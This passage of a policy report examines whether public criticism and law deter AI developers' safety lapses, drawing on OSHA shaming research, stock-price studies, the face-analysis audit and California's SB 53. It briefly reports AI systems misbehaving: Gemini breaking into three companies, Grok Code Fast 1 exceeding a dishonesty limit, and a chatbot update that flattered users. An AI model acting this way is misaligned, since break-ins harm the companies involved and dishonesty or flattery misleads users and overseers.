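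There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's change. If only the most careful company stops, less careful ones may take the lead, and a promise a company expects to break is of little use. Revising it early is also more honest than breaking it later. But the new condition removes the duty to delay when the race is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it is ahead. In July the Future of Life Institute advised it to reverse the change.

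Other companies have made similar allowances for competition. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones, and openly listed the change. That September, Google DeepMind added a provision to weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models. Meta changed its policy on a different basis, replacing "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, but it still requires strong evidence that the safeguards work. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the institute's panel, said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than these policies, which loosen the conditions for release without abandoning them.

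Anthropic had begun to loosen its pledge sixteen months earlier. In October 2024 it replaced the general commitment to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed the next level of safeguards before they were ready. It kept a narrower promise to pause training until certain security measures were in place. Zhu found no mention of the broader change in Anthropic's account of that revision. The 2026 change drew far more attention, partly because Anthropic explained it.

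Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words, but it identifies only 28 of the 86 material changes and omits 27 altogether. One omitted change removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 was one of three revisions for which Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy, although it was the largest. Five weeks later Anthropic published one for version 3.1, which made five material changes. Four weakened a commitment and the fifth added one.

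Anthropic's conduct did not obviously get worse when it weakened its promise. It was holding back its Mythos model when version 3.0 took effect, and in the autumn it delayed training its next major model. Neither step shows what it would do if a rival were ahead, and critics can no longer cite a written promise that would require it to stop.

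## Research on whether bad publicity deters companies

Economists have better data on other industries than on AI companies, whose records are short. Regulators inspect thousands of workplaces and publish the fines, and they sometimes publicise one offender and not another for reasons largely unrelated to their conduct. Stock prices also react to bad news within days.

Some studies separate specific deterrence, the effect on the company that was punished or exposed, from general deterrence, the effect on other companies that saw it. Either can occur without the other, since a company may ignore criticism that deters its rivals, or fix its own fault while its rivals change nothing.

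### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The strongest evidence of general deterrence comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that enforces workplace safety. Inspectors reach fewer than 1% of workplaces a year. In May 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

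*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) concentrates on employers fined close to OSHA's cutoff for publicity, because OSHA publicised only the worst employers and comparing them with all the others would be misleading. An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but was far more likely to appear in the local paper. If it is more or less chance which side of the cutoff a fine falls on, publicity is the likely cause of any later difference. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, would fail if employers or inspectors could push fines across the line, but OSHA never announced the cutoff publicly, and the fines do not bunch on either side of it.

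In a 2017 draft under the same title, Johnson reports that OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. In later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, those near an employer just above the cutoff had an average of 0.45 fewer violations than those near an employer just below it. Because crossing the cutoff only sometimes led to a press release, the effect of one press release is 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 fewer violations. This is a 73% drop from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36.

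The effect disappeared when Johnson replaced the real cutoff with meaningless ones. Two regions used the $40,000 rule before 2009, and in those years the effect appeared there but not in the rest of the country. Workplaces near a publicised employer but in a different sector did not improve. Serious accidents also fell. Over three years, neighbours of employers just above the cutoff had about half as many OSHA inspections triggered by a death, or by the hospitalisation of three or more workers, as neighbours of employers just below it. Employers were therefore probably not just fixing the things inspectors look for.

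The best-known figure from the study is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. That figure counts employers up to 50 km away. Johnson's 2017 draft counted only neighbours within 5 km and put the equivalent at a minimum of 40 inspections. Both inspection figures rely on earlier research into how much a single inspection achieves. In slides on the same study, Johnson (2022) estimated that a press release improved compliance within 50 km about 75% as much as inspecting every workplace there would have.

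### Why the neighbours improved

Neighbouring employers might have improved because they feared OSHA or because they feared bad publicity themselves. Johnson found that violations of the rules named in the press release fell no more than violations of other rules. This counts against the first explanation, because managers who had mainly learned that OSHA was cracking down on, say, missing guardrails would have fixed their guardrails first.

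Workers' reactions are the more likely reason. Workers who read about dangerous conditions nearby can demand safer ones at their own workplace, ask for higher pay or leave. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in the county who belonged to unions and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. On both measures, employers improved substantially where unions were strong and not at all where they were weak, whether or not their own staff belonged to a union. The effect was also larger in places with strong local newspapers. In the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), Johnson suggested that social media might have some of the same effect where local news has declined, but he called this a question for future research.

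Business customers may have mattered too. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson teaches, reports that a flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. It also reports that company lawyers told OSHA's former director that their clients worried more about a press release than about the fine. These are anecdotes, and the second came from an official defending his own policy, but they suggest how publicity might cost an employer money.

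*Public Safety Announcements* (Johnson 2014), the first draft of this research, reported that the effect on neighbours weakened the longer OSHA had been issuing press releases, a less encouraging result for anyone who hopes to use publicity routinely. In the 2017 draft, the effect of any one press release lasted at least three years. Both could be true if employers got used to the policy but still remembered particular stories.

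### The employers OSHA named

The evidence about the publicised employers themselves is much weaker. In 2014 Johnson found that they had fewer violations and lower fines at later inspections than employers just below the cutoff, but most of these differences were not statistically significant, and they changed with how close to the cutoff he drew his sample. For the 2017 draft he added earlier cases from the two regions that already used the rule. With these cases included, the improvements were large and some were statistically significant, but he still called them "suggestive" because there were so few cases. He also had to leave out construction, which accounts for a large share of inspections, because building sites close and a contractor's next inspection may be at a different site.

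The study is good evidence of general deterrence but only weak evidence of specific deterrence. *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), in the trade magazine Safety+Health, blurs this distinction by describing the 200-odd inspections as a measure of compliance by "the offending employer" as well as its neighbours, when the estimate comes from the neighbours.

Publicity may improve safety less at the employer it names than at others. Every employer on both sides of the cutoff had just been inspected and heavily fined, which improves safety by itself and leaves less for publicity to add. Johnson also cites a theory that a company may not think repairing its reputation is worth the cost if customers and workers already think badly of it and it has few chances to prove that it has changed. His results are a limited guide to AI developers because he measured the effect of publicity on top of a fine, and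 critics of AI developers usually have only publicity.

### What bad news costs a company

Economists have also studied how much a company loses when its misconduct becomes public. They measure how far the share price falls on the news, beyond what market-wide movements would explain, and subtract the fines and other legal costs that shareholders should expect. The remainder is the reputational loss, the money the company will lose because customers, suppliers and investors now trust it less.

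The largest losses are for accounting fraud. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, these companies lost 38% of their market value. About a quarter of that loss was the share price returning to what it would have been with honest accounts, and about 9% was the expected legal cost. The remaining two-thirds, roughly 25% of market value, was lost reputation. That is more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million per company.

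Reputational loss measured this way is what remains after subtracting the other parts of the loss, so any mistake in those parts ends up in it. American cases are also hard to date, because an investigation, a charge, a settlement and a shareholder lawsuit may follow one another over several years, with rumours in between. Karpoff and his co-authors added up the share price falls after each announcement, which risks including the effects of other news.

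Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied Britain, where reputational losses were easier to isolate. They began with 341 enforcement cases from January 2001 to January 2011. In that period, the financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange announced nothing until a case was over, then disclosed the misconduct and the fine in a single statement. Shareholders almost never sued afterwards. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. The losses did not depend on the size of the fine, so investors seem to have reacted to the misconduct rather than to the severity of the punishment. Larger companies suffered smaller losses.

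### Who was harmed

Armour and his co-authors also separated cases by victim. When a company had wronged its own customers or investors, its share price fell by far more than the fine. When it had harmed people who did not deal with it, for example by failing to stop money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. In an earlier version of the paper, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011) had found a weakly positive effect.

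Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluting companies lost market value when the news came out, but by about as much as they later paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs, which left hardly any loss to attribute to reputation. According to the investment company Mirova's piece of the same title, the sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with share prices measured over two days around the first press report, but the fines were known for only 148 of them.

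Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and got the same result. In newer cases, they found that share prices fell less and the reputational loss was again too small to distinguish from zero. Wehrly also worked on the original study, so this was not a fully independent check.

The usual explanation is that people care about a company's reputation because it helps them predict how the company will treat them. An investor who learns that a company lied in its accounts has reason to doubt its next accounts and will pay less for its shares. A customer who learns that a factory poisoned a river has learned nothing about the quality of its products, so he may disapprove and still buy them. The results for accounting fraud fit this explanation, since the reputational loss was larger for companies that depended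 more on unwritten trust with the people they dealt with.

Johnson's employers fit the same pattern even though an unsafe workplace does not harm customers, because workers deal with their employer as directly as customers do and must decide whether to stay. Publicity had no effect where unions gave workers little power to act on what they knew.

The pattern is an average, with exceptions. Johnson cites research showing that BP sold less fuel, at lower margins, in the weeks after its 2010 oil spill, which killed 11 workers and released millions of gallons of oil into the sea. Most of the victims were not BP customers. A disaster on that scale can evidently turn customers against a company for harming other people, at least for some weeks, but few of the 478 violations can have received as much coverage.

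Armour and his co-authors wrote about their results on the economics website VoxEU and concluded that fines should be much larger when the victims are third parties. If customers and investors will not punish such conduct, the whole penalty has to come from the law.

### From losses to deterrence

A large loss may not deter managers who don't expect to be caught. In the accounting study, for every dollar by which a company had inflated its market value, it lost that dollar on exposure and a further $3.08. If a company that escapes detection keeps the dollar, cheating is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below about 25% (1 ÷ 4.08 = 0.245). Karpoff and his co-authors very roughly estimated this chance at between 40% and 80%, based on the number of companies that corrected their accounts. But nobody knows how many frauds were never discovered, and if there were many, the true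 chance could be well under 25%.

Research on repeat offenders is closer to the question of specific deterrence, though it mostly concerns legal penalties. Simpson and Koper (1992) followed 38 corporations charged with serious antitrust offences, such as price-fixing, between 1928 and 1981, and asked what made them more or less likely to reoffend. Guilty verdicts seemed to reduce later offences, as did a change in the law that made the offence a felony instead of a misdemeanour, but neither result was robust. Industry characteristics had a much stronger influence. This makes sense, because a conviction does not change the market that made price-fixing attractive.

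Fines appear to deter when the regulator is credible. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fining one plant for water pollution led others to comply as well. As Johnson summarises their results, violations fell across the state after a fine, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. Polluters were therefore responding to the regulator's reputation for punishing and not to any threat to their own reputations, as the share price studies would suggest. In *What Works?*, a review of ways to deter corporate crime, Schell-Busey (2016) recommends combining consistent inspections with cooperation or education for the industry, and expects a mixture of measures to work better than any one of them.

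Companies also respond to bad publicity by promoting their good works. McDonnell and King (2013) found that companies targeted by consumer boycotts issued more announcements of this kind afterwards, especially when the boycott had attracted a lot of press attention. A company may correct the fault as well, so the announcements don't prove that a repair is cosmetic. But they are an easy way to dilute the bad news, and the threat to a company's reputation was enough to prompt them.

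### An audit of face-analysis software

The closest thing to a direct test in AI began in May 2017, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++. They did worst on darker-skinned women, a finding that helped to inspire model cards. The test photographs showed members of parliament, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and of lighter- and darker-skinned people.

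Buolamwini and Gebru announced their results using a practice from computer security, in which researchers who find a flaw tell the company privately, give it time to respond and then publish whether or not it has responded. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with the company names removed. The *New York Times* reported the results with the names on 9 February 2018, and the researchers presented them at a conference two weeks later, along with IBM's reply.

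Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, which was selling face recognition to the police, and Kairos, a small company whose founder had commented publicly on the original audit. The table gives the gap between each program's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best. In August 2018, all five programs had their highest error rate for darker-skinned women.

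| Company | In the original audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. These counts appear to start on the day of the private notice, which would mean IBM had its new version ready around the time of the conference. As with Meta's chatbot rules, the prospect of publicity may have been enough to prompt the companies to start making changes.

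The evidence that the audit prompted these improvements is stronger than the evidence that criticism prompted most other remedies by AI companies. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. Error rates also fell most where the audit had found the fault, by 12 to 14 percentage points for darker-skinned people and by less than 4 for lighter-skinned people, although there was less room for improvement in the second group. Buolamwini was assessing the effect of her own work, which is a reason for caution, but the test was the same both times and the companies had not been given the photographs.

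Raji and Buolamwini think that naming several rivals together helped, because none would want to be the only one that had not fixed the problem. That would explain the speed of the fixes, and perhaps why Microsoft and Megvii released their new versions a day apart.

These are signs of specific deterrence. There were no such signs at Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named. Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%, while both made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Both companies had heard the same news, and 193 days had passed since the *Times* article, about as long as Microsoft and Megvii had needed to replace their programs. Kairos had discussed the problem seriously in public, but its program was still much worse for darker-skinned women than any of the three named companies' programs.

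A major weakness of the comparison is that nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. Their overall error rates in August 2018, 8.7% and 6.6%, were within the range of the named companies' rates from the year before, as one would expect if they had done nothing, but this doesn't prove it. The comparison also covers only five companies. If their programs had differed only by luck, the three named companies would have come out as the best three one time in ten.

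It is unclear why Buolamwini and Gebru's audit did not deter other companies as OSHA's press releases did. OSHA was a permanent agency that could inspect nearby companies next, and those companies' workers could read the newspaper. Buolamwini and Gebru had published one study of three products, and Amazon had little reason to expect to be in a second. When the American Civil Liberties Union later tested Amazon's face recognition, the company replied that life would be much worse "if we outlawed new technology because some people could choose to abuse the technology".

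The named companies made real but narrow repairs. IBM reported a 3.5% error rate for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM's figure was lower because it counted only answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. The repairs also addressed only one task, guessing gender. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms from across the industry, mostly on whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

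In June 2020, during the protests for racial justice in the United States, Amazon paused police use of its face recognition for at least a year. IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to the police until there was a federal law. By then civil rights groups, shareholders and members of Congress had been citing the 2018 audit for two years, including in several letters to Amazon.

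## The argument that reputational pressure prevents later lapses

People who urge critics to keep up the pressure on AI developers usually want more than repairs. They expect a developer that has suffered bad publicity, or watched a rival suffer it, to avoid the next lapse. That expectation rests on five premises:

1. Lapses come to light.
2. Someone the developer depends on, such as its customers, staff or investors, then punishes it.
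3. The punishment costs the developer more than it gained by cutting the corner.
4. The developer can change whatever caused the lapse.
5. Rivals notice and change their own conduct.

Criticism can deter the company it names even if rivals ignore it, but only if the other four premises all hold. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41%. The premises probably aren't independent, since the lapses everyone can see are often the ones customers punish, and this overlap would raise the figure.

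### Whether lapses come to light

Developers' own documents expose some lapses. In February 2026, OpenAI rated a new programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for hacking. Critics read its safety framework as requiring extra safeguards at that rating against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on The Midas Project's work, notes that OpenAI conceded on page 29 of the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous. Critics could dispute OpenAI's compliance only because it had published both the framework and the report.

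Other lapses stay hidden for months or years. OpenAI's exit agreements dated from 2017 or earlier but became public only in May 2024. Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September, after releasing at least two more models. These delays understate the problem because they come only from lapses that eventually became public. A manager who expects a lapse to become public two models later, if at all, has little reason to fear criticism now.

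Staff could shorten the delay, but whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a breach of the law. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted an expert report's warning that a company might break its own safety policy without breaking any law. The state has since given some protection to employees who assess or manage serious safety risks. It covers taking concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but does not cover telling a reporter.

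### Who punishes a developer, and how much

The studies of share prices suggest that it matters whom a lapse injured. If a safety report is missing, the customer still gets the same product. The people most at risk are members of the public whom someone might use the model to harm, and most of them have no dealings with the company. In the British study, companies lost no market value from harming people who had no dealings with them. A chatbot that flatters or insults its users injures the customers themselves, which helps explain why companies withdrew such products within days.

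A missing report does harm some people the developer needs. Businesses that build on a model want to know how it fails, and researchers who joined a company for its safety work may leave. Staff seem more likely than customers to punish a developer, given Amodei's account of recruits and the OSHA finding that publicity worked where workers had power. Still, the 2024 resignations at OpenAI led the company to release former employees from the exit terms but did not get the safety team the computing power it had been promised.

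The leading companies kept growing through the criticism. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, while critics were attacking its exit terms, its missing GPT-4.1 system card and an update that flattered users. In late September 2026, days after OpenAI had stopped training for the second time, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearing $20 billion when Gallagher wrote, soon after the company had loosened its pledge to pause. By the end of July the figure was above $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters. Both companies might have grown faster without the scandals, and demand was rising quickly enough to hide a loss of several billion dollars. But a manager deciding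 whether to delay a launch would find little in these figures to suggest that a scandal costs more than the delay.

### Whether the developer can change the cause

A developer can easily fix a late document, as Google's record since 2025 shows, but a launch rushed because of competition is much harder to fix. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a dangerous capability could force Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept building. He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Gallagher, who quotes him, also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training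 would not tolerate commitments that reduce returns.

This objection also weakens the premise about punishment, because investors, who have the most power to punish a developer, may punish it for being careful.

Competition leaves companies some room for choice. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, and OpenAI cancelled a launch, but neither example shows that a company would do the same when a rival was about to overtake it. Competition is also a poor excuse for a missing system card when the developer has already run the tests. Public criticism should therefore work better on omissions that are easy to fix than on decisions about launch dates.

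### Whether rivals act

Neighbouring employers improved after OSHA's press releases, and Anthropic probably searched its old test runs because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in. The missing cards in 2025 are evidence against this kind of deterrence. Reporters and newsletters had been criticising Google for about three weeks when OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, and xAI released Grok 4 without one in July. Some developers may have published on time because they saw the criticism of Google, but outsiders would not know, because a report that appears on schedule attracts no notice.

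Rivals also see how little a lapse hurts a company. A competitor watching Google in 2025 saw that its model was popular despite three weeks of complaints about a late model card, and could have concluded that an early launch was worth the criticism.

### Did the law do the work?

Several of the remedies came at about the time new laws began to require them. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced on 29 September 2025 that Gavin Newsom had signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its stricter duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

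AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must also publish a report before or when it releases a new frontier model, summarizing its tests for catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

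The European Union's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Developers can sign a Code of Practice that explains how to meet them. Gallagher describes the code's obligations as similar to California's. According to Zhu, signatories must review their frameworks at least every twelve months and give the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the text changed.

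| Remedy | Date | Relation to the laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cancels its exit terms | May 2024 | Before both |
| OpenAI opens its Safety Evaluations Hub | May 2025 | Before both |
| Google publishes a card with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | One day before the EU duties |
| Meta deletes its rule on romantic chats with children | August 2025 | Outside the subject of both |
| xAI publishes a framework and the Grok 4 card | 20 August 2025 | 18 days after the EU duties began |
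| xAI revises its framework | 30 December 2025 | Two days before California's act |
| OpenAI and Anthropic delay training | August 2026 to January 2027 | California's act does not require a pause |

The law explains the on-time documents well, particularly the December revision of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which cites the California act. It explains much less about the withdrawn products, the exit terms or the pauses. It probably didn't force the disclosure of the 2026 break-ins either. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but most of the categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so critics can't use them. The state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

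The criticism of 2025 and the California act may not have prevented a shorter version of the earlier lapse. On 12 February 2026 Google upgraded Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material gain in performance. When The Midas Project asked about them, Google said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had run further checks. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which led Gallagher to suspect that users had been given an unannounced model for seven days.

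Zhu found no improvement in how openly developers revise their frameworks. Developers left 60% of the material changes at least partly unannounced in three revisions made before the act took effect, and 67% in five revisions made afterwards. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, although the act requires a justification for any "material modification". The act does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether xAI broke the law.

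The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. With annual revenue of $20 billion, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes. If the act changes conduct at large companies, the fine is unlikely to be the reason. Their lawyers may insist on compliance whatever the penalty, or their managers may fear the publicity of a state lawsuit over safety. In the second case, the legal and reputational explanations overlap because the law works partly through reputation.

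### Does criticism backfire?

A more pessimistic argument is that criticism leads developers to promise less. Critics can quote a company's framework against it only if it has one, and an awkward test result can embarrass a company only if the company publishes it. On this view, the invented developer Cedar withdrew its promises because it had learned that they exposed it to criticism.

xAI offers the most suggestive example. Critics cited its limit on dishonesty against it when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it, and the company later dropped the limit. But it kept the limit for ten months after that breach, and Zhu counts 24 of 48 commitments that xAI weakened, removed or moved in the revision that dropped it. If xAI had picked those 24 at random, both of its numerical limits would have been among them about a quarter of the time (24/48 × 23/47). The loss of the limits is therefore weak evidence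 that xAI was retreating from its critics.

Anthropic's conduct fits the account in a different way, because legal liability deterred the company from promising more and critics had little to do with it. Just before California's act took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The act penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework, so each extra promise adds to the company's legal exposure. Although Anthropic had endorsed the bill, it still had a reason to write as little as the law allowed.

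Anthropic's leaders also gave reasons other than criticism for loosening the voluntary policy. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Companies do not always admit that embarrassment moved them, but competition is a sufficient explanation in this case. Publishing almost nothing did not protect xAI either, since rival researchers attacked it unusually harshly in July 2025. After years of bad publicity, Meta added 57 commitments to its framework in one revision.

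### How criticism feeds the law

Defenders of public criticism can answer both rival accounts by arguing that laws depend on such criticism. Critics help establish what a good report contains, collect evidence that companies fall short, and build the public support that legislators need.

The history of California's act gives this reply some support. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, saying that regulation needed a firmer empirical basis, and then convened a group of experts. Their June 2025 report drew on what companies had published and, according to a California State Senate press release, found that the companies' "own reporting reveals concerning capability jumps". In its July analysis of SB 53, the Assembly committee complained that model cards varied widely in detail. It also quoted the Gemini 2.5 Pro card's warning that a revised model might soon reach a critical level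 for hacking, and a similar warning about biology from OpenAI. Because of these examples, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to require developers to disclose their danger thresholds, and a version of that requirement survives in the act. Critics may also have contributed by pressing Google to publish its missing results sooner.

The lapses also became arguments for the bill. The news report *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* linked the bill to Google's late report and OpenAI's missing one, although it overstated Google's delay as "months". The legislature found that "not all developers" were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Encode AI, a co-sponsor, said the bill would write voluntary commitments into law and "level the playing field". Making the commitments law partly answers the worry about backfiring, because a large developer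 can no longer avoid the basic duties by promising nothing.

Criticism had less influence over how strong the act would be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed in its September analysis the changes legislators had made to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made companies' assessments of their internal use of models confidential. The act also lets each developer write its own standards. Gallagher reports Dean Ball's view that this is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose good standards.

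A year later, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws evidently did not think those laws were enough, since they asked the companies for an independently verified agreement to slow the development of more powerful models (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, 2026).

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that outsiders can see the conduct and that a competent body can demand an explanation and impose consequences. Critics mostly help outsiders see the conduct. Google could ignore a reporter's question more easily than an attorney general's. But accepting this reply means giving up part of the original argument, because publicity would then prevent later lapses only where a legislature took up the complaint,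 and the five premises were supposed to work without one.

### Observations that would count for each account

Improvements that no law requires would support the argument that reputational pressure deters lapses. Children's chatbots and image generators are better places to look for them than model cards, because California's act is about catastrophes and could itself explain better model cards. It would be good evidence if the companies that critics named made lasting improvements and their rivals then did the same.

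If the law is responsible, developers just above California's $500 million revenue threshold should publish fuller reports than similar developers just below it, whether or not anyone has criticised them. Johnson used the same kind of comparison for OSHA's fines. There are too few AI developers for a proper statistical test, but a consistent difference would still be informative. Documents that shrink towards the legal minimum would also suggest that the law is responsible.

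Researchers could test the backfire account on the commitments Zhu has traced by marking those that critics had publicly cited against a developer. If developers later weakened the cited commitments more often than the others, criticism would be a likely cause. If they weakened both groups at the same rate, competition or general loosening would be a better explanation.

If criticism contributes to new laws, new legal duties should resemble lapses that critics have recently exposed, and bills should be less likely to pass without such exposure. California's two bills are a poor test of this because the one that passed followed a run of missing reports but was also much weaker than the one Newsom had vetoed.

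Congress could provide a sharper test by following the White House's March 2026 recommendation to override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks at the federal level. California's act gives way to federal law wherever the two conflict. If developers stopped publishing reports on time after such a change, that would show how much timely reporting had depended on state law. Continued reporting would be evidence for the effect of reputation, although European duties or habit could also explain it.
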